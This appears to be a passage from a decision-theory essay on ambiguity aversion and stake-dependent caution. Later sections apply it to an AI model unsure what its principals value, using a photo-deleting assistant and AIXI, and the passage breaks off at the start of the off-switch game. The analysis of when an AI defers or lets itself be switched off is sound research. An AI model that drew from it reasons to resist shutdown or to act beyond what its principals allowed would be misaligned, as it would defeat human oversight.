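The multiplier agent with θ = 10 refuses the running gamble when the stake is above about 22 utils. Suppose someone offers it a hundred of these gambles for 1 util each, all decided by the same event. Judged alone, each gamble is worth 0.78 utils to the agent, so it accepts every one and expects to be 78 utils better off. But together they amount to a single gamble for 100 utils, which the agent values at −77, so it would give up as much as 77 utils to get out of the gambles it has accepted.

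A maxmin agent who allows a probability of at most 0.4 for the bad state avoids this. It values each gamble at 0.2 utils and the hundred together at 20, so it accepts them whether they are offered singly or together. For any fixed set of probabilities, the lowest expected utility of a bundle is at least the sum of the lowest expected utilities of its parts. A maxmin agent therefore never refuses a bundle if it would accept each part separately.

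It can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent thinks the share of red balls in Ellsberg's unknown urn is between 0.4 and 0.6. It can bet on red, on black or on both, and each bet costs 0.45 utils and pays 1 if it wins. Each bet is worth only 0.4, so an agent who considers them separately refuses both. Together they cost 0.9 and pay a sure 1. Any rule that rewards hedging can lead to this mistake, because an agent who considers one bet at a time misses that the bets hedge each other.

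### Independent gambles and shared doubts

The multiplier agent can safely judge gambles separately if they are independent under its baseline. The average of exp(−u/θ) for two independent gambles together is the product of their separate averages, and the logarithm in the formula turns this product into a sum:

V(f + g) = V(f) + V(g).

A hundred independent running gambles for 1 util are therefore worth 78 utils, only 2 less than their mean.

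Separate events are not always independent in this sense, because the same doubt may apply to all of them. Suppose each gamble depends on a separate draw, with replacement, from the same urn. The agent gives a weight of 0.9 to a composition under which the bad result has probability 0.05, and 0.1 to one under which it has probability 0.55. The baseline for each draw is still 0.1, so each gamble alone is still worth 0.78.

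| A hundred gambles for 1 util | Sum of separate values | Value together |
|---|---|---|
| On independent events | 78 | 78 |
| On draws from one unknown urn | 78 | 8 |
| On a single event | 78 | −77 |

Under other stake-dependent rules, an agent can accept each gamble separately but refuse the bundle, even when the gambles are independent. Hill's confidence rule, with stakes set by the worst consequence, treats a hundred independent gambles as a possible loss of 100 utils, although the baseline probability of losing them all is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. At those stakes, the highest probability of the bad state in the earlier numerical example is 0.6. If this limit can apply to every gamble at once, the bundle is worth −20, while the separate values add up to about 30. The smooth agent with φ(t) = −1/t and 100 utils also accepts each gamble and refuses the bundle, because losing every gamble would leave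 it with nothing and −1/t falls without limit as t approaches zero.

### Which rules allow separate judgement?

Bracketing is economists' term for judging decisions separately. In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) study people who play several unrelated games at once and receive the sum of the payoffs. They ask which theories of play let players treat each game separately. They also require that, under the theory, players choose one action less often than another if the first action's payoffs are stochastically worse, meaning that they are never more likely to exceed any given amount and are less likely to exceed some amounts.

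If these conditions hold and the theory treats all players alike, Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that players must rank actions by a number Φ that never falls when payoffs improve and that adds up over independent gambles. An earlier theorem shows that every such Φ is a weighted average of terms of the form

K_a(X) = (1/a) ln E[e^(aX)],

where X is the uncertain payoff and E is its expectation. The multiplier value with θ = 10 is the term with a = −0.1. The limits as a goes to 0, −∞ and +∞ are the mean, the minimum and the maximum.

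This excludes rules whose premium depends on level. A sure gain of k is independent of every gamble, so Φ(X + k) must equal Φ(X) + k. Caution can still vary with scale, since

K_a(tX) = t K_(at)(X),

which means that multiplying a gamble by t has the same effect on the premium's share as dividing θ by t. Only the mean, the minimum and the maximum are unaffected. Sandomirskiy and colleagues show that if a change of scale must not upset a player's indifference, Φ has to be a weighted average of these three.

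The payoffs in these games are uncertain because other players randomise, and each player anticipates the odds. The theorem therefore concerns attitudes to probabilities that a player takes as given, and it doesn't justify judging gambles separately when the same event or doubt affects several of them. People may do so anyway. Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by James Bland in which most subjects treated combined games separately even when this cost them money.

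### Judging the whole or keeping a running total

An agent can avoid the grouping problem by choosing a policy for all its decisions at once. If the multiplier agent could choose how many of the hundred gambles on one event to accept, it would take eleven, which together are worth 5.1 utils. To choose such a policy, it must know which offers are coming and how their results are related. It must also decide what the policy should cover, since its existing commitments may depend on the same event.

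Alternatively, the agent can keep track of its unsettled gambles and judge each new one by how much it would change their total value. The eleventh gamble raises the total by 0.05 utils and the twelfth would lower it by 0.05, so the agent stops at eleven without needing to foresee the other offers. But the order of the offers now matters. An agent with eleven ordinary gambles would refuse a twelfth that gains 1.1 utils instead of 1 in the good state, although it is better than any the agent holds. The total must also include gambles accepted by everyone who acts for the same person or organisation. If a hundred branch managers each accept one gamble, the firm is exposed to all hundred even though no manager has broken a limit.

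### When past luck changes the choice

A multiplier agent can forget gambles once they are settled, because adding the same utility in every state doesn't change its choices, but an agent whose caution depends on how much utility it already has can't. The smooth agent with φ(t) = −1/t, whose limit is 0.8 times the utility it already has, refuses the running gamble for 90 when it has 100 utils. If a few small gambles go well and bring it to 115, its limit rises to 92 and it accepts the gamble for 90, even though it has learned nothing about the odds. If bad luck had instead left it with 80 utils, it would refuse gambles for 70 that it would have accepted at the start.

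Someone could defend this by saying that the gains provide a cushion. The defence works best if utilities add up over a lifetime, because past gains then still count towards the agent's total. But the agent should then count future gains too. If it ignores 15 utils that it is certain to receive tomorrow, it will refuse the gamble for 90 today and accept it tomorrow. To avoid this reversal, it again has to judge its prospects as a whole.

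### A plan that news overturns

News can change a choice even when the stakes stay fixed. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, gives the example of an investor in a start-up testing its only drug. She has solid evidence that the probability of regular performance is 1/3, but doesn't know how the other 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. Suppose she is a maxmin agent who puts the probability of good performance between 1/6 and 1/2, and values each million dollars at 1 util.

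| Investment pays $10 million if performance is | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|
| Regular or bad | 5 |
| Good or bad | 6.67 |
| Regular | 3.33 |
| Good | 1.67 |

She has the same preferences as Ellsberg's subjects in the three-colour problem. She prefers "good or bad" to "regular or bad", but "regular" to "good".

Suppose the company will announce only whether performance is bad. If it isn't bad, "regular or bad" pays what "regular" pays, and "good or bad" pays what "good" pays. Consequentialism, the principle that only outcomes still possible should matter, then requires her to choose the same way in both pairs. Dynamic consistency requires her choice after the news to match her plan for it. To satisfy both principles, she would need the same preference in both pairs from the start, which she doesn't have. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*,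 states more generally that preferences that respond to ambiguity must violate one principle or the other.

If she applies Bayes' rule to every probability in her set, then after learning that performance is not bad, she puts the probability of regular performance between 0.4 and 0.67. A bet on "regular" is now worth 4 to her and a bet on "good" 3.33, so she switches to "regular" if she can, although she had planned to hold "good or bad".

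She may therefore refuse to hear the announcement. If she chooses without it, she gets an investment worth 6.67. If she can choose after hearing it, she knows she will end up with "regular or bad", which she now values at 5. She would sacrifice up to 1.67 utils to avoid free information.

### Commitment, foresight and restricted beliefs

She could commit herself to the original plan. She would then keep the bet on "good" after the good news, although she would choose "regular" if she were deciding afresh. Her reason would be the $10 million she would have received if performance had been bad, even though bad performance is no longer possible.

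She could also plan with foresight, choosing the best plan among those she expects to carry out. The economist Robert Strotz introduced this approach, known as consistent planning. Theorists usually describe it as a game between a person's present and future selves. Siniscalchi (2010), in *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, instead derives it from a single person's preferences over decision trees, which set out the possible sequences of news and choices. Foresight stops her from making plans she won't follow, but it also leads her to avoid the announcement.

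Another possibility is to restrict her beliefs. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that a set of probabilities should be rectangular, meaning that it combines every probability it allows for the news with every probability it allows for what follows. The investor's probability of bad performance ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and her probability of regular performance, given that it isn't bad, from 0.4 to 0.67. Once her set includes all combinations, "regular or bad" is worth 5 and "good or bad" only 4.44, so she no longer changes her mind. But the overall probability of regular performance now ranges from 0.2 to 0.56, even though she had solid evidence that it was 1/3.

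Hill argues that the apparent conflict comes from using the theorist's decision tree instead of the investor's. If the investor thinks the company might also report nothing, she has to plan for that case too. She might then prefer "good or bad" if she hears nothing and "regular or bad" if she learns that performance is not bad. Her initial preference agrees with one of these later preferences, so she is not inconsistent. Hill also proves that if the investor expects only an announcement of bad or not bad, dynamic consistency requires her beliefs to be essentially rectangular, and then she would not have Ellsberg's preferences.

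On this view, she refuses information only when it would replace other information that she expected to receive. For example, she might reject a report on whether performance is bad if it came instead of the full results. This is a good answer when she is unsure what the company will report. It is less convincing if she learns the reporting schedule for certain, since the schedule gives her no evidence about the drug and no reason to doubt the figure of 1/3.

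### Updating beliefs by confidence

Applying Bayes' rule to every probability in a set also works badly when an agent starts out knowing almost nothing. A venture capitalist who thinks an untested drug's cure rate could be anything from 0 to 1 may still have that full range after the first trials. If she keeps only the rate that best fits the results, she jumps from ignorance to a precise belief. But someone who starts with a single probability can't recognise that the model itself was wrong. As an example, Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, quotes Goldman Sachs's finance chief, who in August 2007 reported "25-standard deviation moves several days in a row".

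Hill proposes that new evidence should lead people to give up the beliefs in which they have least confidence. For each set C in a confidence ranking, the agent keeps only the probabilities p that satisfy

p(E) ≥ ρ(C),

where E is what the agent has observed and ρ(C) is a threshold. It then applies Bayes' rule to those that remain, and drops any set with none left. The threshold is lower for larger sets, so it takes stronger evidence to rule out a probability when the agent demands more confidence.

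For example, suppose an agent plays the running gamble repeatedly and thinks the rate of bad results is fixed, but isn't sure what it is. It then sees three bad results in a row, which have probability b³ if the rate is b.

| Confidence | Rates before | Threshold | Rates after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.05 | none |
| Medium | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.22 to 0.4 |
| High | 0.02 to 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.1 to 0.6 |

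Before the losses, the agent could rely on a rate of 0.1 for small gambles, but now it has to use the medium set even for those. A Bayesian who was certain that the rate was 0.1 would not have changed their estimate after the losses.

The rule doesn't specify which thresholds to choose. It also doesn't prevent the investor from changing her mind, because her method of updating is a special case of the rule.

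Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) examined Alpha Cut, another rule that distinguishes between more and less credible probabilities in a set, in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*. They found problems with how it represents ambiguity, whether it avoids sure losses and how well its decisions turn out. In their simulations, players repeatedly saw four coin tosses and then bet on the next one or abstained. A standard Bayesian who began with a uniform distribution over the coin's possible biases did at least as well as every alternative tested so far. The players aimed only to maximise payoffs, so the simulations show how much caution can reduce payoffs but not whether the reduction is justified in decisions with much more at stake.

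### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2009) argues that theorists should not treat Ellsberg's choices as rational, because they would then also have to accept behaviour most economists would find absurd, such as refusing information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision. The investor either refuses information, if she uses foresight, or bases her decision on a payoff that is no longer possible, if she uses commitment. The paper also objects that theories of ambiguity aversion offer no useful account of how beliefs should change with evidence. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *Rejoinder* (2009) acknowledges that the Bayesian approach doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable in the first place.

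In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But he thinks people can reasonably suspend judgement between several probabilities, and that they should then aim for robust choices, which take all these probabilities into account and do not favour one option arbitrarily.

His main example is a version of Pascal's wager with many rival gods. If a god exists, a secular life is worth −10 utils, following that god 9 and following a rival −11. If there is no god, a secular life is worth 0 and a religious one −1. Someone who knows nothing about which god exists might find each faith attractive, but has no reason to choose one over another. If one of m gods exists, choosing at random among their faiths has an expected utility of −11 + 20/m. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so a secular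 life is better than a random choice of faith whether or not a god exists. The argument no longer applies if only one faith is available.

Nehring concludes that a robust choice can rightly depend on the other options. He gives a further example with three states about which the agent knows nothing:

1. The options are (0, 0, 0), (3, −2, −2), (−2, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 3). The three gambles are equally good, and choosing between them at random gives −1/3 in every state. The agent should take the sure 0.
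2. The options are (−3, 2, 2), (0, 0, 0) and (2, −3, −3). The agent has no reason to favour either gamble, and an even mixture gives −1/2 in every state. It should again take the sure 0.
3. Adding (3, −2, −2) to every option in the second menu gives (0, 0, 0), (3, −2, −2) and (5, −5, −5). Nehring holds that adding the same profile to every option should not change the choice, so the agent should now take (3, −2, −2).

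The agent thus chooses (0, 0, 0) over (3, −2, −2) from the first menu but makes the opposite choice from the third. Standard choice theory rules this out because it assumes that one option is better than the other whatever the menu. Nehring replies that a robust choice is a judgement about which option is best supported within a particular menu.

This does not justify letting caution depend on the stakes. Nehring's independence axiom requires robust choices to stay the same when every option is scaled by the same factor or shifted by the same profile. Under the rule he proposes, the agent tosses a fair coin between two options when neither is better under every reasonable probability. If the bad state's probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the agent would toss a coin over the running gamble whether the stake was 1 util or 1,000. Nehring considers letting the difference in stakes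 decide, but rejects this as not robust enough. He also shows that, given his other axioms and a continuity condition, anyone who insists on ranking options the same way in every menu must use maxmin with the full set of reasonable probabilities. He calls this only "semi-rational", and it doesn't allow the set to widen with the stakes either. He does accept that a sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities is unnatural, and Hill's confidence rankings start from this point.

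### Which objections depend on the stakes

The table shows which problems can arise under four of the rules.

| Problem | Fixed maxmin | Multiplier | Smooth, φ(t) = −1/t | Confidence rule, worst consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses bets separately that together give a sure gain | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accepts gambles separately but refuses them together | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Does so even if the gambles are independent | no | no | yes | yes |
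| Past gains change its choices | no | no | yes | yes |
| News can overturn its plans | yes | no, if no odds are given | yes | yes |

The objections about plans and information also apply to maxmin with a fixed set, so stake-dependence can't cause them. They arise when preferences violate the sure-thing principle. Multiplier preferences satisfy that principle when no option involves given odds. In that case, a multiplier agent can update its baseline by Bayes' rule and keep to its plans, but it can't share the investor's preferences.

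Measuring the stakes by the worst consequence adds another way for plans to fail. In the earlier asteroid example, the agent plans to decline the running gamble for 1 util even if the asteroid misses, but accepts it once the asteroid has missed. A rectangular set would not prevent this reversal, because the agent has switched from one set to another. Measuring the stakes by the largest difference between the options within a single state would prevent it.

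The most serious problem specific to stake-dependence is that an agent can accept gambles separately but refuse them together, which defeats the purpose of being more careful when more is at stake. Anyone who wants the multiplier agent to risk 100 utils on one event can split the gamble into a hundred parts and offer them separately. Keeping a running total prevents this, but only if the agent recognises that all the parts depend on the same event.

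## Uncertainty about what the principals value

A trustee, a guardian or an AI assistant can know exactly what an action would do and still not know whether the people it acts for, its principals, would want it done. To apply the models to this kind of doubt, we replace the states of the world with value hypotheses. A value hypothesis is one candidate account of what the principals value, written as a utility function. With n hypotheses, the profile of an act f is

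(u₁(f), u₂(f), …, uₙ(f)),

where u₁(f) is how good f is if the first hypothesis is correct, and so on. When the doubt is about facts, a single utility function scores different consequences. Here the consequences stay the same and the utility functions differ.

Philosophers study a closely related problem called moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe a woman who knows everything her £20 would achieve if she spent it on malaria nets, but doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Computer scientists study assistance games, in which a human and a machine pursue the same utility function but only the human knows what it is.

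### Are there probabilities for values?

Uncertainty about what the principals value is ambiguity when there are no agreed probabilities for the competing hypotheses. People can open an urn or test a medicine, but they can rarely test a hypothesis about values decisively. The principals' choices are evidence, but the same choice can reflect what they want or a mistake about how to get it. Two careful observers of the same behaviour can therefore reach different probabilities, and they have no record of settled cases to show whose probabilities are more accurate.

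A Bayesian would reply that the agent can assign its own probabilities to what its principals might value, then choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues defend a similar rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, as their default. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory. They don't think their conclusions depend on having exact probabilities.

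*Confidence in preferences* (Hill 2012) also supports the Bayesian, although it proposes an alternative to probabilities. Hill argues that people can't be uncertain about their own current preferences in the way they are uncertain about a share price, because a preference and the person's view of it are not separate things. The usual arguments for probabilities therefore don't apply to one's own current preferences. But he accepts that they apply to beliefs about other preferences, such as one's own future ones, and an agent's beliefs about its principals' preferences seem to belong in this group.

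This reply works only if the principals have a settled ranking of the options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who can't compare two options at all. If a machine forces them to choose, they may choose differently each time, and the machine will treat them as irrational. The machine's probabilities are meant to describe a hidden ranking, which these people don't have.

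The average also requires a well-defined collection of hypotheses. In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) argues that the average is undefined under minimal assumptions about what counts as a moral theory. He extends the argument to every theory of decision under moral uncertainty, so it doesn't favour the cautious rules.

### Units and levels

A utility function has no natural unit or zero, which doesn't matter when there is only one function. With several, someone has to make the units comparable by deciding how many utils under one hypothesis count as much as one util under another. Some rules also require comparable levels, so that one can say whether being at 3 utils under one hypothesis is better than being at 2 under another.

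The woman who manages her father's affairs has two hypotheses about what he values. The comfort hypothesis is that he mainly wants money for good care, and the family hypothesis is that he mainly wants his relatives to keep the house. She gives each a baseline probability of ½. Each profile in the table lists the number for the comfort hypothesis first. The maxmin rule uses every probability from 0 to 1, and the dispersion rule takes the mean and subtracts half the mean absolute deviation.

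| Scores | Sell | Keep | Expected utility | Maxmin | Dispersion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 0) | (1, 2) | sell, 2 to 1.5 | keep, 1 to 0 | keep, 1.25 to 1 |
| 3 added under family | (4, 3) | (1, 5) | sell, 3.5 to 3 | sell, 3 to 1 | sell, 3.25 to 2 |
| Family scores doubled | (4, 0) | (1, 4) | keep, 2.5 to 2 | keep, 1 to 0 | keep, 1.75 to 1 |

Adding 3 to the scores under the family hypothesis raises both averages by 1.5, so expected utility still favours selling. The other two rules switch from keeping to selling, because the addition raises selling's worst score from 0 to 3 and narrows its spread, while keeping's worst score stays at 1 and its spread widens. But both sets of scores describe the same preferences for the father under each hypothesis. Expected utility has its own weakness, because doubling the family scores reverses its choice.

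A similar problem arises for AIXI, a theoretical model of a general learning agent that weighs all computable accounts of its surroundings. Some of these accounts eventually stop making predictions, so the agent's probabilities no longer add up to 1. The missing probability could represent the agent's death, after which it earns nothing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance about how the history continues. This gives a set of probabilities and, if the agent is pessimistic, a maxmin rule.

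In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the history. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. On the death reading, always choosing action 1 is worth 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3. Subtracting 1 from both rewards changes these values to 0 and 1/3, which makes action 2 better, because the subtraction lowers the rewards of a living agent but not the zero it gets when dead. On the ignorance reading, the worst continuation always gives the lower reward, so action 2 is better both before the subtraction (4/3 to 1) and after it (1/3 to 0).

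The agent in this example is ignorant about the future, not about values, but the example shows how much can depend on where zero lies. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating missing probability as ignorance does not alone justify pessimism. Likewise, even if an agent that acts for others should have a set of probability distributions over value hypotheses, it needs a further reason to judge every act by the distribution that is worst for that act.

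### Rules that need no comparison

Comparisons across hypotheses are so hard to justify that some philosophers try to avoid them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. They choose the option that maximises

(u₁(f) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(f) − d₂)^p₂ × …,

where p₁ is the agent's probability for the first theory and d₁ is the utility under that theory of the disagreement point, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Options include lotteries between acts. If we multiply one theory's utilities by a positive number, the product changes in the same proportion for every option. If we add a constant, it cancels out. The theories therefore need neither common units nor common levels.

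The drawback is that the rule can't respond to the size of a decision. Suppose an agent can do a task that is worth *a* utils under one hypothesis, which has probability 0.9, and −*a* under the other, which has probability 0.1. It can also decline, which is worth 0 under both. If the disagreement point gives each hypothesis its worst available result, the bargaining solution is to do the task with probability 0.9, whether *a* is 1 or 1,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the tension between avoiding comparisons across hypotheses and responding to the stakes. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better overall.

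A rule whose caution differs between large and small tasks must depend on the units of utility, because multiplying every utility by 1,000 has the same effect on the numbers as choosing a smaller unit. Such a rule therefore needs even more information about the utility scale than maxmin does.

| Rule | Comparable units | Comparable levels | Fixed size for a util |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | no | no | no |
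| Expected utility | yes | no | no |
| Maxmin with a fixed set | yes | yes | no |
| Multiplier preferences | yes | yes | yes |
| Multiplier preferences, gains over a default | yes | no | yes |

### Measuring from a default action

The last row of the table uses a common device. The agent picks a default action, such as doing nothing, and scores every other act by how much better or worse it is than the default under each hypothesis:

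gain of f under hypothesis i = uᵢ(f) − uᵢ(default).

Adding a constant to one hypothesis now makes no difference, because the constant cancels out. The units still have to be comparable.

But the default gets an advantage. In the original scores for the house, the gains from selling are (3, −2) if keeping is the default, and the gains from keeping are (−3, 2) if selling is the default. Suppose the daughter puts the probability of the family hypothesis between 0.4 and 0.7. If keeping is the default, the lowest expected gain from selling is −0.5, so she keeps the house. If selling is the default, the lowest expected gain from keeping is −1, so she sells it. Under a maxmin rule, an alternative beats the default only if it is better at every probability in the set. An expected utility agent would make the same choice whichever option was the default.

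Choosing a default requires a judgement about which action to favour when in doubt. Doing nothing can itself cause harm, since an empty house decays and its pipes may burst. It is also ambiguous once an agent has started to act. For someone who has moved half the furniture out, it could mean stopping now or putting everything back. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same problem in choosing a disagreement point, the outcome if moral theories fail to agree. They consider the worst option under each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's favourite option with a chance equal to the theory's probability, and doing nothing. They point out that no obvious fact determines what that outcome would be.

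The minimax regret rule measures options against the best one available instead of a default. Jobst, a decision theorist writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions it as one way to handle both ambiguity about facts and moral uncertainty. An option's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best option under that hypothesis, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Selling the house has regrets of (0, 2) and keeping it (3, 0), so the daughter sells. No option has a built-in advantage, but the choice can now depend on options she doesn't take. Suppose she could also give the house to a grandson, with scores of (0, 5). The largest regrets become 5 for selling, 3 for keeping and 4 for giving, so she keeps it.

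### Small tasks and large ones

When declining is the default, the task worth a or −a, depending on what the principals value, is the same gamble as in the running example. Suppose an AI assistant looks after a family's photographs and considers deleting the blurred ones. On one hypothesis the family wants an orderly collection, and on the other it treasures every picture. A maxmin assistant with a fixed set of probabilities would delete any number of pictures if its highest probability for the second hypothesis is below ½, and otherwise would refuse to delete even one. A multiplier assistant with θ = 10 would delete a few pictures but not the whole archive, because it refuses tasks with more than about 22 utils at stake.

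The second pattern looks more sensible, but it is harder to sustain when the doubt is about values than when it is about facts. All the deletions depend on the same question about what the family values, so the assistant has to keep a running total, like an agent offered a hundred gambles on one event. Unlike that agent, the assistant may never be able to settle the total, because no event will reveal which hypothesis about the family's values was right.

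### Confidence in preferences

Hill's 2012 theory allows for more caution in important decisions without using utilities. Its nested sets contain complete rankings of the options instead of probabilities, and the smallest set contains the most plausible rankings. Someone may be confident that sacrificing one life to save a thousand is better than letting the thousand die, less confident when the number saved is ten, and less confident still when the ten are petty criminals. The first preference holds throughout a larger set of rankings than the other two.

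Every decision comes with an importance level i, and the more important the decision, the larger the set D(i) that the person consults. From a menu S, the person may choose

every x in S that is at least as good as every other option in S, according to every ranking in D(i).

If no option passes, the person defers the decision if possible, like a secretary who makes many choices for her boss but leaves the serious ones to him. Hill proves that choices fit the theory exactly when they satisfy three conditions. Two adapt standard consistency requirements to decisions of equal importance. The third is that an option acceptable in an important decision remains acceptable in a less important decision among the same options.

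The theory needs no comparable units or levels because it relies on unanimity between rankings. But rankings don't show how much better one option is than another, so the theory gives no way to identify a good compromise. Suppose the photo assistant can delete some pictures, move them to cheap storage or leave them alone. The more plausible ranking puts deletion first, storage second and leaving them alone last. The other ranking reverses this order. For an unimportant decision, the assistant uses only the more plausible ranking and deletes the pictures. For an important one, it uses both rankings and defers because no option is best on both. If it can't defer, it follows Hill's rule and chooses the option in which it has most confidence. This is again deletion, even though storage might be nearly as good as the best option on each ranking.

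Hill also suggests how a group could combine its members' confidence, which matters for an agent with several principals. Each member orders all possible rankings by plausibility, giving 0 points to the most plausible, 1 to the next and so on. The group adopts the ranking with the fewest points in total. Suppose one member gives ranking A 0 points and ranking B 3, while two others give B 0 and A 1. A has 2 points in total and B has 3, so A beats B even though most members favor B, because the member who favors A is more confident. Adding the points assumes that a one-point difference is equally large for every member, so the problem of comparable units returns in another form.

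### How much is at stake depends on the values in doubt

Hill's 2012 theory takes the importance of a decision as given. In his examples, a household, a regional government and an international body choose among the same recycling policies, and the international body's decision clearly matters most. In his later theory, Hill calculates the stakes from utilities but assumes that the decision maker is fully confident in them. An agent that is unsure what its principals value can't make that assumption. It needs to know the stakes to decide which value hypotheses to take seriously, but its estimate of the stakes depends on that decision.

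Three tasks for the photo assistant show how the obvious measures fail. The tidy hypothesis has a baseline probability of 0.9, and the sentimental one almost 0.1. The extreme hypothesis, that destroying any image is a grave wrong, has a probability of one in a million. All scores are measured relative to doing nothing.

| Task | Tidy | Sentimental | Extreme | Baseline mean | Largest loss | Irreversible deletion? |
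|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one blurred duplicate | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1,000 | 0.08 | 1,000 | yes |
| Delete the whole archive | 50 | −450 | −1,000 | about 0 | 1,000 | yes |
| Show private letters to a neighbour | 1 | −60 | 0 | −5.1 | 60 | no |

If the size of the baseline mean measures the stakes, deleting the archive has the lowest stakes of the three decisions, because the large gain and the larger but less likely loss cancel out. Averaging the absolute values of the gains and losses would fix this. But any average depends on the baseline probabilities, and caution was supposed to protect against errors in them.

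The largest loss under any hypothesis doesn't depend on probabilities, but using it here means that the extreme hypothesis determines how the agent treats every deletion. A similar problem arises when an asteroid may strike whatever the agent does, but the agent can avoid that problem by considering only the differences between its options. That doesn't work here, because the options differ enormously under the extreme hypothesis.

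Theorists of moral uncertainty call this fanaticism, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list it among the main criticisms of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Caution that grows with scale makes it worse. Suppose a task gains 1 util under every hypothesis except one, which has a probability of one in a million. An expected utility agent refuses the task only if the loss under that hypothesis exceeds about a million utils, whereas a multiplier agent with θ = 10 refuses if the loss exceeds about 115. If the loss exceeds about 138 utils, the multiplier agent refuses however large the gain is under the other hypotheses.

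The same agent hardly responds to an extreme hypothesis that favors acting. If acting would do unlimited good under a one-in-a-million hypothesis, the agent will accept a loss of at most 0.00001 utils under the other hypotheses. Because the agent measures gains and losses from the default, the default determines which extreme hypotheses influence its choice. A hypothesis on which inaction is catastrophic is treated as one on which acting brings a huge gain, so the agent nearly ignores it.

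One could limit the damage by giving every hypothesis the same range of utilities. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related method, variance voting, which gives each theory the same variance. If the range is 100 utils over a broad, fixed list of possible acts, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a million could make the multiplier agent refuse only tasks worth less than about 0.22 utils under the other hypotheses. But if the agent rescales the utilities for the options in each decision, deleting one picture and deleting the archive count as equally large losses. Even with a fixed list, equalizing the ranges exaggerates the stakes under a hypothesis on which the principals care little about anything the agent can do.

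A physical measure, such as whether an action is irreversible or how many people it affects, has the same value whichever hypothesis is true. The duplicate and the archive score the same unless the measure also counts the pictures. It doesn't count the neighbour reading the letters, because no letters are lost, even though the family can't make the neighbour forget them. Counting the disclosure as irreversible would require deciding that what the neighbour knows matters. Almost every action changes something permanently, so choosing which changes to count is itself a value judgement. Inaction can also be irreversible, for example when a deadline passes.

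The agent could look for a consistent answer instead of an independent measure. Suppose it consults the extreme hypothesis only when a task could lose more than 100 utils under the hypotheses it is consulting. The archive could lose 450 without the extreme hypothesis, so the agent must consult it. The letters could lose 60 either way, so the agent doesn't have to. For the duplicate, consulting and not consulting are both consistent, because the possible loss is 1,000 if the agent includes the extreme hypothesis and only 0.1 if it doesn't.

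If the agent started from the most plausible hypotheses and added others only when necessary, it would choose deletion in this case. This approach stops extreme views from governing trivial choices, but the agent never consults a minority view about matters that only the minority considers serious. That is a risk because some practices that most people once thought harmless turned out to be grave wrongs. The agent could also leave two decisions unranked if the hypotheses disagree about which matters more. Hill shows that his theory still works when importance levels are only partly ordered, but the agent must then decide separately how much confidence each unranked decision requires.

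### Which kind of variation is wanted?

An agent that acts for others has a reason to be more cautious at larger scales, whatever anyone's attitude to ambiguity. Most evidence about what people value comes from everyday decisions. An assistant that has watched a family throw away blurred pictures has learned something about whether they would keep the next one, but much less about whether they would keep their whole photo archive. The range of reasonable probabilities is therefore wider for large tasks than for small ones. But this argument supports caution about unfamiliar tasks, and a large task can be familiar. A broker who has handled similar sales for a client for twenty years has good evidence about what the client wants from the next one, even if it is worth millions.

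Caution that falls with level is harder to defend. It makes the agent bolder when it believes that its principals are doing well, and that belief depends on the same doubtful values. For example, the smooth agent with the curve φ(t) = −1/t and a level of 100 utils accepts tasks with stakes of up to 80. It does a task that gains 75 under the likely hypothesis and loses 75 under the other. If it records this as a success, it puts the level at 175, raises its limit to 140 and accepts a second such task with stakes of 130. If the other hypothesis is correct, the agent raised its limit because it measured its success by the wrong values, and the level has actually fallen from 100 to 25 and then to −105.

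A more careful agent with the same curve would record the result of the first task under each hypothesis, as (175, 25), and then refuse every further task of this kind. This prevents the spiral, but it requires levels that are comparable across hypotheses and a zero that is meaningful under each one. The agent must also keep tracking the less likely hypothesis when all its own measurements show progress.

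The same curve makes the agent timid when the principals are badly off. At a level of 20 utils it refuses tasks above 16, so it may withhold substantial help from people in trouble because it isn't certain they want it. Reversing the pattern would make the agent most daring when it thinks the principals have little to lose, and it could be mistaken about that too. A premium that doesn't vary with the level avoids both problems, because the agent doesn't need to judge how well off its principals are.

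## When a cautious agent should act, ask or defer

So far the photo assistant has had to choose between deleting the family's pictures and leaving them alone. It could also ask the family. But questions take up people's time and the answers can be wrong, so the assistant needs a way to decide when to ask.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility, but doesn't know how much utility U a particular action would give her. It can do one of three things:

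- Act at once, which gives her U.
- Switch itself off, which gives her 0.
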